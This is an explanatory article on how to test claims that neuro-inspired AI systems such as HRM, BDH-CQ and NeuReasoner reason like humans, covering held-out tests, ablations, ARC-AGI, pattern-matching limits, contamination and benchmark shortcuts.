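# How to test the claim that a neuro-inspired AI system reasons like a human

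## Neuro-inspired systems and what is claimed for them

A neuro-inspired system is an AI system with at least one part, learning rule or division of labour that its makers justify by reference to the brain or a theory of cognition. The practice is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, trying to describe how the human nervous system works, treated each neuron as a device that is either on or off and argued that a network of them could perform simple calculations. Their description became the foundation of the artificial neural network, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025).

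Some recent systems draw on the brain specifically for ideas about reasoning, and their developers make large claims for them. The researchers behind Dragon Hatchling, a language model from the startup Pathway, propose that it could bridge the gap between AI and "more human-like cognition", according to Live Science's *New 'Dragon Hatchling' AI architecture modeled after the human brain*. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) assigns "slow, abstract planning" to one of the two networks in its system, HRM. Statements like these conflate where a design came from with how the finished system gets its answers. Distinguishing the two takes some vocabulary, which a very small example can introduce.

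### A toy network and the tools for testing it

In one kind of puzzle, one cell of a two-by-two grid has a colour and the other three are blank. The answer is the same grid with all four cells in that colour. Nine colours and four positions give 36 such puzzles.

A designer builds a neural network to solve these puzzles. The network takes in the grid as numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs another grid. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, mostly multipliers, are called parameters, and they start out random. Training means giving the network a puzzle, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and shifting each parameter slightly to reduce the error, thousands of times over. The training data are the puzzles used for this, and the test data are the puzzles used to score the network afterwards.

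Suppose a tester sets aside four of the 36 puzzles at random, the designer trains the network on the other 32, and the network then solves all four. It may still not have learned any general rule about colours. The 32 training puzzles almost certainly include every colour, so the network may have stored nine unconnected facts, such as that a grid with a 4 in it goes with a grid full of 4s. A better test sets aside the four puzzles that use colour 8, which the network could solve with a general rule but not with stored facts about the other colours. This is a held-out test, meaning a test on material that the tester keeps from the system and its developers and that differs from the training material in a stated way. A network that has never seen an 8 may fail only because the symbol is new to it, so a fair tester would let it see 8s in some other exercise, such as copying a grid unchanged.

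Now suppose that the network passes, and that the designer credits a memory module modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region that matters for forming memories. A baseline and an ablation can each test that explanation. A baseline is a conventional model used for comparison, usually a transformer, the standard architecture of today's language models, in which each layer lets every element of the input draw on every other. If a transformer of the same size, trained on the same 32 puzzles, also solves the colour-8 puzzles, then solving them does not require a hippocampus-like module. Wang and colleagues ran such a baseline, "Direct pred", which keeps HRM's training set-up but uses an ordinary transformer. In an ablation, the tester removes, replaces or disables one part of a system and measures what changes. Here, that means taking out the memory module, training the network again and comparing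 the scores. If the score holds up, the module was not responsible for it.

### How an ARC-AGI task works

The two-by-two puzzle comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, which uses it to illustrate the format of ARC-AGI. The researcher François Chollet began this series of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in 2019. Each ARC-AGI task has its own rule, which the solver has to find, whereas the rule in the toy example never changes.

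A task begins with demonstration pairs, typically two to five according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then receives a test input and has to produce the whole output grid, including its dimensions. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In the guide's example, the demonstrations show a 1, a 4 and a 6 each filling its grid, and the test input has an 8 in the bottom right corner. Most tasks are harder, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which a grey column divides the input into two panels, and the output marks the cells that are occupied in both. The grid has no labels for overlap or alignment.

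Solvers may give two answers per test input, so results are often reported as pass@2, the share of tasks on which at least one of two submitted answers is right (pass@k for k answers). The official score for version 2 differs slightly because some tasks have more than one test input. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes it as the fraction of test inputs the solver gets right in each task, averaged over all tasks. The same paper lists 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks and 240 hidden tasks. Half of the hidden tasks are "semi-private", and ARC Prize also uses these to measure commercial models.

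The hidden tasks and varied rules are meant to make memorising useless. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes version 1 as a test of finding a new rule from very little data, and version 2 as the same format with more steps and more rules to combine. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 task and about 300 seconds for a version 2 task. Version 3 replaces this format with interactive games that come without instructions. For version 2, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported four teams above 85% on the private tasks in the competition results of December 2026, with a top score of 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. High scores on these grids are no longer rare, and how a system reaches them is now the more interesting question.

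### What designers borrow

Designers can base four features of an AI system on neuroscience or psychology: the network's structure, its learning rule, its memory, and the roles that a prompt assigns to a language model.

HRM is the main example of borrowed structure. Wang and colleagues start from the observation that higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer stretches of time than lower areas do, and they couple two networks that run at different speeds. The fast, "low-level" network L updates its state at every step, using the puzzle and the current state of the slow, "high-level" network H. After every T steps H takes in what L has arrived at and updates once, which gives L a new context to work in. In symbols, $x$ is the encoded puzzle, $\ell$ is the state of L, $h$ is the state of H, and an arrow means that the result on the right replaces the state on the left:

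$$\ell \leftarrow L(\ell, h, x) \ \text{at every step}, \qquad h \leftarrow H(h, \ell) \ \text{at every } T\text{-th step.}$$

After a set number of these cycles, the system produces an answer from the state of H. A refinement loop then repeats the process, starting each pass from the final states of the previous one so that the answer can improve. The loop stops when a small extra output signals a halt or when it reaches the maximum number of passes. The system has 27 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in a language model, and it learns each kind of puzzle (Sudoku, mazes, ARC-AGI) from about 1,000 examples. For Sudoku and ARC-AGI, the training data also includes altered copies of these examples, such as rotated or recoloured grids.

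Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since applied the design to text in *HRM-Text*, published in May. They built a one-billion-parameter language model from slow and fast layers, and cite the loop between the brain's frontal and parietal regions as their inspiration.

A learning rule determines which parameters change after an error, and by how much. *A Survey of Brain-Inspired Mechanisms for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Leon, 2025) describes a simple rule from a line of work modelled on the fruit fly's sense of smell. After each example, only the connections from the most active units to the correct answer change, so that new learning disturbs less of the old. HRM's learning rule also draws on the brain. The usual way to train a network that loops is to trace the error back through every step, which requires storing the entire history of the computation. Wang and colleagues think the brain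 is unlikely to do this, and they trace the error through only the last state of each network.

BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter system that Pathway presented in August 2026 as a successor to Dragon Hatchling, borrows its approach to memory from the brain. It reads the demonstrations of an ARC-AGI task one after another, updating a memory state with each, and then works on the test input with that state as context. Its parameters stay fixed throughout, so whatever it learns about the new task is in the memory state. Engdahl and colleagues list persistent state and continual adjustment among the principles that "biology got right", but they call the design "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative".

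Giving a model roles named after brain networks borrows the least from neuroscience, because it leaves the model itself unchanged. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) uses four prompts, called "Neuro Lenses", each named after a large-scale brain network. The language lens tells the model to attend to the wording of a problem, the multiple-demand lens to make structured comparisons, the theory-of-mind lens to consider what the people in the problem believe, and the default-mode lens to imagine a course of events. At each step the model picks one lens, pairs it with a second prompt drawn from a psychological theory of reasoning, and answers using both. One model with one set of parameters does all of this, so the division into brain networks exists only in the instructions. *NeuReasoner* states, "We do not claim these lenses simulate human cognition".

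### What "reasons like a human" can mean

The makers of these systems define reasoning differently. Wang and colleagues define it as devising and executing complex, goal-directed sequences of actions. Javadov and colleagues follow the erotetic theory of reasoning, in which a reasoner tries to answer an implicit question by keeping several alternatives open and ruling some out as information comes in. Both definitions are respectable, but they offer little guidance on how to test a system.

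A narrower sense of reasoning is more useful for that purpose. It means reaching an answer by applying rules or relations that also work on cases unlike those seen in training. Pattern matching means reaching an answer through similarity to training cases, so it succeeds less often as that similarity decreases. The toy network with its stored facts matches patterns, while a network that can fill the grid with any colour applies a rule. The two look the same on puzzles that resemble the training data, and their results differ only as the test cases become less like it. A real system may be somewhere in between, with a rule that works on small grids, for example, but fails on large ones. People also match patterns much of the time, so evidence of pattern matching does not by itself show that a system is unlike a person.

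"Like a human" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to behaviour or to process. Behavioural likeness means that the system matches people in which problems it gets right, what errors it makes, which problems are hard for it and how long it takes. Process likeness means that it uses the same steps and representations as people to produce the answer. A printed table of solutions to all 36 toy puzzles would match a careful adult's answers on every one, but it uses none of the steps by which the adult reaches them. Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of a shared process, since any competent method produces the same answers. Shared mistakes are better evidence, because there are many ways to be wrong, but they are not conclusive, because two quite different mechanisms can make the same mistake.

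### Why inspiration is not evidence

Inspiration from the brain is a fact about the origin of a design. If it were evidence that the finished system works as people do, the same evidence would apply to far too many systems, including the transformer used as a baseline, which is also a neural network descended from the work of McCulloch and Pitts.

Simplification and training can each leave little of the original idea in the working system. HRM's two speeds, for instance, were inspired by slow and fast brain rhythms, theta waves at 4 to 8 cycles per second and gamma waves at 30 to 100, but Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that the two modules are "conceptual abstractions" that do not map onto particular frequencies. Training matters even more, because the design does not make H a planner. The two modules have the same architecture, four transformer layers each, and *Dissecting Hierarchical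 Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that they start from different initial values. Apart from that, H initially differs from L only in its position in the circuit and how often it updates. If H plans, it learned to do so in training, and one has to examine the trained network to find out. Wang and colleagues leave open which algorithm HRM carries out, and describe the resemblance they find between its internal states and those of the mouse cortex as correlational.

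A model can also behave like people without any brain-inspired module. Leon describes Meta-Learning for Compositionality, a method that trains a standard transformer on a long series of short exercises with invented words. The resulting model matched the way people generalise to new combinations and reproduced human-like errors.

Because brains reason, a system that copies their features may have a better chance of reasoning as they do. This is a decent argument for building the system and testing it, but it depends on having copied a feature that matters, and designers seldom copy just one. Wang and colleagues give a biological motive for six features of HRM: its hierarchy, its two speeds, its feedback connections, its learning rule, its correction after every pass, and its ability to stop early on easy problems. A high score for the whole system doesn't show which of these features produced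 it, or whether any of them did.

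## Turning the label into claims that can fail

No result can refute the sentence "this system reasons like a human" as it stands, because its defenders can always change what they mean by it. If the system fails on unfamiliar puzzles, they can point out that people fail too. If its mistakes look nothing like people's, they can cite its brain-inspired design instead. A tester can prevent this by splitting the label into three claims and testing each separately.

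The reasoning claim is that the system does more than match patterns. The likeness claim is that its behaviour or its process matches that of people. The component claim is that a named brain-inspired part causes the system's success. Each claim needs a prediction, a result that would refute it, and a rival explanation that the test must rule out.

| Claim | Prediction | Refuting result | Rival explanation to exclude |
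|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Accuracy holds up as test cases move away from the training cases in a stated direction | Accuracy falls to that of a solver that only reuses familiar fragments | The test material leaked into training, or a shortcut gives the answers away |
| Likeness in behaviour | The system's errors and difficulty order agree with people's better than a conventional model's do | The conventional model agrees with people just as well | Some puzzles are hard for any solver, or the training data contained people's answers |
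| Likeness in process | Changing a particular internal state changes the answer as a theory of human reasoning predicts | The answer stays the same or changes in some other way | The change disrupts the network generally |
| Component | Replacing the part with an ordinary one and retraining lowers the score | The score holds up | The replacement has fewer parameters, less computation or poorer tuning |

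None of these claims follows from another. A pocket calculator can multiply numbers that nobody has typed into it before, so it applies a rule for multiplication, but its design is not based on the brain and it does not make the mistakes people make. A table of 1,000 people's answers to each puzzle in a test, including their mistakes, reproduces human behaviour on that test but contains no rule.

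The component claim can also be true on its own. Suppose the hippocampus-like module in the toy network stores nine unconnected facts about colours, and the score collapses without it. The module causes the network's success, but only by memorising those facts. The reverse is true of the transformer trained with Meta-Learning for Compositionality, which shows human-like behaviour but has no brain-inspired component.

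### Measuring the reach of pattern matching

The claim that a system reasons like a human is hard to test while the limits of pattern matching are vague. Two groups have tried to define those limits precisely for simple tasks.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) draws each problem as a computation graph, in which every node is a value and arrows run from the inputs of a step to its result. For 7 × 49, the step 7 × 9 = 63 gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6. Adding the carry to 7 × 4 = 28 gives 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. A training problem such as 7 × 19 also contains the step 7 × 9 = 63. If a model works by matching familiar parts of these graphs, it should do better on problems whose parts occurred often in its training data.

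The language models that Dziri and colleagues tested showed this pattern. The partial computations needed for a problem had appeared in training significantly more often when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on the kinds of problem it had seen and much worse on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps did not fix this. The written steps also didn't reliably show how the model reached its answers. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the right answers came with at least one wrong step.

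A model can also get part of an answer right through a surface pattern. The last digit of 7 × 49 depends only on the 7 and the 9. Dziri and colleagues measure such dependence by relative information gain,

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about one element of the output and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the inputs $X$ are known. For the last digit of a product, given the last digits of both factors, the value is 1. A tester can calculate this in advance and give no credit for those parts of the answer.

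GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful. However, the link between frequency and success is a correlation, and models may do better on common partial computations because those are easier. A decline on larger problems is also ambiguous, because a solver that has the right rule can still make slips. If it slips on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, independently each time, it completes $n$ steps without error with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With slips on 2% of steps, that is 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty. Its accuracy therefore declines smoothly, whereas the accuracy of a solver that depends on familiar pieces should drop suddenly once problems exceed the sizes seen in training.

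Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, offer a way to draw the boundary before the test. They define pattern matching as swapping fragments that behaved alike in the training data. Suppose, for example, that a place and a month determine a season, and that the season and a person determine what that person wears. The training data never mention seasons, but they include these three cases:

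- Oslo, January, Ana: coat
- Sydney, July, Ana: coat
- Oslo, January, Ben: scarf

"Oslo, January" and "Sydney, July" have the same result for Ana. A learner that swaps one for the other can predict that Ben wears a scarf in Sydney in July, even though that case is not in the training data. It cannot make a prediction for "Lima, August, Ben", because no training case includes Lima in August, so the learner has no fragment to swap for it. A person who knows that August is winter in the southern hemisphere can still answer "scarf".

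In the general definition, two fragments are functionally $k$-equivalent if the training data contain at least $k$ pairs of inputs that differ only in which of the two fragments they contain, and the outputs agree in every such pair. The $k$-coverage of the data is the set of all inputs that can be reached from a training example by repeatedly swapping functionally $k$-equivalent fragments. A larger $k$ means stronger evidence. Ana's coat is a single shared case, so $k = 1$, and it could be a coincidence, since Ana may wear the same coat in autumn.

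Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 examples of a two-step task like this one, with 50 symbols and randomly generated tables in place of seasons and clothes. Accuracy rose with $k$ inside the coverage but stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, outside it, however long training continued. The amount of data needed for near-perfect accuracy on new combinations of familiar steps grew roughly as the number of symbols to the power 2.26, so doubling the symbols required almost five times as much data. Larger models did not need less data, and the exponent stayed the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

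Chance performance outside the coverage does not count against these models, because the tables were random and no person could have guessed a missing entry either. The result is useful for interpreting high scores. With only 5,000 training examples, every test case built from familiar steps lay inside the coverage for $k = 1$, so a perfect score on those cases would not be evidence of anything beyond swapping. Success outside the coverage requires another mechanism, and Chang and colleagues suggest two: using a general property of a step, such as the fact that order does not matter in addition, and reusing an operation in a new position. A test of the reasoning claim needs tasks with such regularities and test cases that swapping cannot solve.

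Both methods require access to the training data, which is feasible for HRM because its training set is small, but rarely for a large language model. Chang and colleagues' definition also covers only fixed-length inputs with a single output symbol, so it excludes whole ARC-AGI grids. For these grids, a tester can at least list the operations, sizes and combinations in the training data and state which ones the test adds.

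### Counting what the system started with

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks and allowing for how difficult the generalisation is. He regards skill at a known task as weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. If two systems start with the same knowledge and each solve 60% of a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but one needs 1,000 examples and the other a million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

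For a fair comparison with people, Chollet wants tests to assume only the kinds of knowledge that people probably have from birth, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. A tester who takes this approach must count everything a system was given. HRM's small number of original examples counts in its favour, but the rotated and recoloured copies count as further experience, and the decision to make them drew on the designers' knowledge of the puzzles.

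Others doubt that the measure captures intelligence as a whole. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one form of intelligence but questions whether it is all we intuitively mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built on this definition may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The measure is also incomplete as a test of human-like reasoning, because a system might learn a new skill quickly and still apply it only to cases close to the examples.

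### The objection that people match patterns too

If people also rely on familiar patterns, it may seem unfair to hold pattern matching against a machine. Chollet gives an example from the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points. People use perceptual strategies to solve it almost perfectly when there are few points on a flat surface. Their skill does not carry over to finding the longest route, although the logic of the two tasks is nearly the same. On that task, people do worse than one of the simplest methods, which is always to go to the farthest point.

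The tests measure degree and reach. Chollet treats general intelligence as a spectrum, and a tester can treat rule use the same way by reporting how far accuracy extends beyond the training cases, in which direction, and where people's accuracy breaks down on the same material. The same result can then support one of the reasoning and likeness claims while weakening the other. Failing where people fail supports the claim that a system behaves like a person, even though the failure shows a limit to its reasoning. If a system easily multiplies ten-digit numbers, it has exceeded the limits of human working memory, so it has longer reach but is less like a person.

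### Whether the test measures what its name says

Even a held-out test well outside the training data can measure something other than reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Of these benchmarks, 18.5% were about reasoning. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because reviewers agreed only moderately when two coded the same article.

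Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, as an example. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a model scores only when its answer exactly matches the correct one. But a model may get a problem wrong because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic mistake, or get it right because the problem was in its training data. Scores did drop significantly when researchers tested models on new, similar problems. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people use it to test logical reasoning. When a term has no agreed definition, they recommend at least stating what it excludes, for example that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning".

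Comparing several tests can show that a test's name is misleading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic criteria. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and this agreement should be specific to that ability (discriminant validity). If a group of systems ranked the same way on ARC-AGI as on a test of copying large grids without error, ARC-AGI might be measuring careful copying as much as rule discovery. A tester would need a second, differently presented test of rule discovery to find out.

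### How three teams word their claims

The wording of a claim determines how much of this testing is possible. *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi, 2025) proposes a framework that combines attention, memory, executive control and other functions modelled on the brain. It claims to "demonstrate" how the framework enables generalisation and context-aware reasoning, but supports this with diagrams and case studies and reports no experiments. One table matches weaknesses of conventional AI with biological remedies. For poor generalisation, it lists the hippocampus and association cortex as the biological basis and robust performance on unfamiliar data as the impact. This is a reasonable research agenda, but it specifies no measurement that could count against the claim. To test it, someone would have to build the hippocampus-like part, specify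 the unfamiliar data and predict how much worse the system would perform without that part.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, make a narrower claim for a planner developed at Graz University of Technology with partners in China and Italy. Their paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, also takes the hippocampus as its model, but it describes a working system. During exploration, the network learns to represent each situation as a point $s$ in an abstract space, so that an action $a$ moves the point by a predictable amount $Va$. It also learns a matrix $W$ that converts the difference between two points into an action leading from one towards the other. To plan a route to a goal $s^*$, it applies $W$ to the difference $s^* - \hat{s}_t$, adds random noise, selects an action $a_t$ and calculates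 the next point,

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \hat{s}_t + V a_t.$$

It then repeats the process from there without carrying out any action. Because of the noise, each run can give a different plan.

In the navigation experiment, Lin and colleagues kept the training path out of a quarter of the area, and the planned routes could still pass through it. This is a held-out test with a clearly stated difference between training and test. Success here doesn't require sophisticated reasoning, though, because the map is nearly flat and $W$ is linear, so a direction learned in one part of the area is valid in the rest. The planner does apply a relation that works in new places, but the relation is simple and the design makes it easy to learn.

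Lin and colleagues' likeness claim is about rodents. They say the planned routes qualitatively resemble those that neuroscientists have decoded from the rodent hippocampus. They also limit the component claim by noting that the model works without its simulated place cells, the cells that fire at particular locations. The abstract makes the stronger claim that "a core feature of brain intelligence" does not require deep networks or large language models. The publicity was more modest. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain-Inspired AI Uses Cognitive Maps*, the team does not intend to rival language models, and Wolfgang Maass, one of the researchers, says the work is at "a relatively early stage of development".

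Wang and colleagues make bolder claims for HRM. They present it as an advance toward "general-purpose reasoning systems", describe the high-level network as a module for "abstract, deliberate reasoning", and liken its internal states to the mouse cortex. They also report that performance on version 1 of ARC-AGI more than doubled when they replaced the transformer in their baseline with the hierarchical design and let the model stop early.

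HRM has published scores and a baseline, so people can test these claims, but the experiments support narrower ones. Wang and colleagues trained HRM from random starting values for each benchmark. Its success on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI therefore shows that one design can learn several skills when trained on each separately, which falls short of general-purpose reasoning. The comparison with the transformer changed both the hierarchy and the stopping rule, so it cannot separate their effects. A claim closer to the evidence is that HRM learns these puzzles from a small set of examples better than a transformer trained on the same set.

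### A test plan to fix in advance

Before seeing any results, testers should write and date the plan and give a copy to someone outside the project. The example below is for an imaginary system with a hippocampus-like memory module, whose makers say it reasons like a human on grid puzzles that combine two operations, such as mirroring and recolouring. The thresholds are illustrative. Several steps follow recommendations by Bean and colleagues.

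1. Write each claim as one sentence with a stated scope. Reasoning: the system works out operations from examples and applies them in longer chains and on larger grids than in training. Likeness: its errors resemble those of adults. Component: the memory module causes its success on the new puzzles. State what does not count, such as recalling a stored answer.
2. List everything the system starts with: training puzzles, altered copies, built-in knowledge, and any contact its developers have had with the test.
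3. Have an outsider make and keep three sets of held-out puzzles. Set A combines familiar operations in new pairs, which swapping fragments may be enough to solve. Set B chains three operations. Set C uses larger grids. Add a copying exercise on large grids, to catch failures that have nothing to do with rules.
4. Define failure for the reasoning claim. For example, it fails if accuracy on sets B and C is no higher than that of a program that only swaps familiar fragments. Estimate from the error rate per step how much decline to expect from slips alone.
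5. Specify the comparison models: a transformer with the same data, size, computation and tuning, and a copy of the system with an ordinary layer in place of the memory module, trained from the beginning. The component claim fails if the replacement costs less than five percentage points on sets B and C.
6. Give the same puzzles to 100 adults, with the same number of attempts. The likeness claim fails if the system's errors match theirs no better than the transformer's errors do. If the makers also claim likeness in process, name the internal state to change and predict the new answer.
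7. Fix the number of puzzles, the number of training runs and the statistical test, and give reasons for the sample sizes.
8. Decide how to score incomplete grids and failed runs, and how to classify errors.
9. Write down the conclusion that will follow from each combination of results. If the system passes on sets B and C but does equally well without the memory module, for instance, its makers may say that it reasons about these puzzles, but they may not credit the hippocampus.

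## Building held-out tests that memory and shortcuts cannot pass

The person who writes the held-out puzzles has five jobs, in this order: state what is new in them, split the material accordingly, remove near-duplicates, hide part of the set from everyone who works on the system, and look for ways to score well without reasoning.

### Degrees of novelty

A test can be new in its items, combinations, lengths, rules or whole tasks, and success supports a different conclusion in each case.

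| What is new | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | A 6 in the top left corner, when training had a 6 only in the other corners | The system has done more than store each puzzle with its answer |
| Combinations | Mirroring followed by recolouring, when training had each only alone | It can join familiar operations, or at least swap familiar fragments |
| Lengths and values | Chains of five operations, when training stopped at three | It can keep applying an operation beyond the range it practised |
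| Rules | Demonstrations of an operation that no training puzzle uses | It can find an unfamiliar rule from examples |
| Whole tasks | A game without instructions, for a system trained on grid puzzles | It can work out the goal as well as the rule |

Most new rules are made of old parts, so a tester should be careful about calling a rule new. Vakde claims in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post about a small puzzle solver, that the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks already contain every concept the evaluation tasks require. If so, a high score is evidence that a system can build unfamiliar rules from known concepts, but not that it can acquire a new concept.

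In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues showed how much test results depend on the kind of novelty. They used puzzles modelled on a common intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing picture from eight candidates. A program generated 1.2 million training puzzles from rules such as "the shapes grow along each row".

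The team's best network solved 62.6% of test puzzles generated in the same way as the training puzzles. It did about as well, at 64.4%, when training used every second shade and size and the test used the ones in between. When training used the lower half of the range and the test used the upper half, accuracy fell to 17.2%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. These networks are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the first two results alone would have suggested that the network had learned the rules. Accuracy may have fallen because the network had no general rule, or because it had trouble perceiving shades it had never seen, like the toy network faced with its first 8. A separate exercise in matching dark shades could help distinguish these explanations.

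### Splitting the material and removing near-duplicates

A random split produces new items but adds little other novelty. To add more, the tester has to withhold a feature, such as every chain longer than three, and keep the rest of the puzzle constant. If long chains also come with larger grids, a failure could be due to either. Engdahl and colleagues followed this principle in some of their tests of BDH-CQ, the system from Pathway that stores demonstrations in a memory state. Their program kept the grid at 12 by 12 cells, with three demonstrations and a fixed set of colours, and varied one property at a time.

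The next step is to find test puzzles that are training puzzles in disguise. A grid puzzle has eight orientations (four rotations, each with or without mirroring), and its nine colours can be swapped in 9! = 362,880 ways, so one puzzle can appear in up to 2.9 million forms. A program can avoid comparing them all by reducing each puzzle to a standard form. It renumbers the colours in each orientation by order of first appearance, then keeps the version that comes first in numerical order. Two puzzles with the same standard form are the same puzzle. The program also has to try the demonstrations in different orders, because reordering them can change the standard form.

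By this standard, the 36 toy puzzles with one coloured cell count as one puzzle. Withholding colour 8 is therefore a real test only if the designer has not trained the network on recoloured copies. HRM's developers used such copies for ARC-AGI, so a puzzle that differs from its training data only in colour would be a poor test of HRM.

Generated puzzles are especially repetitive. Engdahl and colleagues removed 24% of a pool of puzzles written by a language model because they were duplicates, and further batches added few new forms of the most repetitive types. They also found a puzzle whose official answer contradicted its demonstrations. In another set, their program had left a necessary rule out of some demonstrations, so they had to correct and rerun 240 tasks. A few people should therefore attempt every held-out puzzle before any system does, because failure on an unsolvable puzzle is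 not evidence about a system's reasoning.

### Why part of the test has to stay hidden

A test is contaminated when information about it reaches the system before testing. The simplest case is a test puzzle that appears in the training data. Developers can also contaminate a test by designing training puzzles with it in mind, or by keeping whichever version of a system scores best on it. Suppose a team trains 100 versions, each with a long-run accuracy of 30%, and reports the best score on a public set of 400 puzzles. If the versions make their errors independently, the best score will be about 36% through luck alone.

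Hidden tasks reduce these risks, so the organisers of ARC-AGI report leading scores only on semi-private and private tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The semi-private tasks are less secure than the private ones because testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to the company's computers. ARC Prize also runs a programme that certifies scores on hidden tasks, and a panel of outside academics audits the process.

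Scores often drop when a system moves from public to hidden tasks, as HRM's did. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. Such a gap makes it unreliable to compare one system's public score with another's hidden score, though it doesn't prove contamination, since the public games may be easier. Case and Danger make this comparison in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* for AlexNot, a solver inspired by a theory of how the mind shares information among its parts. They describe its 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 as on par with the top three private scores of 2025.

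A public set also lets researchers select results by score during the test. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with software in which a language model writes each game's mechanism as a program and plans within it. They ran one model, reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model, and kept the higher score for each game. This rule depends on the official score, which a solver would not have when facing a hidden game.

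### Searching for shortcuts

Even secret, carefully split puzzles can have answer choices that reveal the right answer. The best-known case is RAVEN, a set of matrix puzzles from 2019 in the same format as those of Barrett and colleagues. Its designers made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong ones include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most candidates are large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver can find the answer without looking at the matrix by choosing the most common value of each attribute.

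Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, confirmed that neural networks could learn this shortcut. A network that saw only the eight candidates chose correctly about 94% of the time. To repair the set, they generated the candidates as a tree, starting with the right answer and a copy with one attribute changed, such as size. They then copied both with a second attribute changed, and all four with a third. For each changed attribute, exactly four of the resulting eight candidates have the right value, so a majority vote is tied. On the repaired puzzles, the network that saw only the candidates scored about 14%, near chance. A leading network that saw the whole puzzle dropped from about 91% to 46%, which suggests that much of its original success came from the flaw.

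A tester can remove the information that reasoning requires and see whether the system still succeeds. On ARC-AGI, this means withholding the demonstrations. Nobody can reliably infer the rule without them, so a system that still produces the right grid for many tasks has probably memorized those tasks or found a clue in the test input. Task names and grouping might also give away the rule. Engdahl and colleagues checked this by testing BDH-CQ on ConceptARC, a collection of 160 ARC-like tasks sorted by concept. BDH-CQ solved 95 tasks when they had meaningful names and were grouped by concept, and 96 when the names were meaningless and the groups were mixed, so the names and grouping do not explain its score.

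### Changing the rule or the wording

When a language model is trained on much of the internet, nobody can list everything in its training data. A tester can instead take a familiar task and change a rule so that a remembered answer is wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this for eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In one, models had to add numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62, the solver adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100, whereas a model that recites ordinary addition answers 89.

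Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows another in the new base, to check that the models had understood the change. The models, including GPT-4, often did better than chance under the changed rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones. They also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. A changed rule therefore has to be rare, or the model may have learned it in training too.

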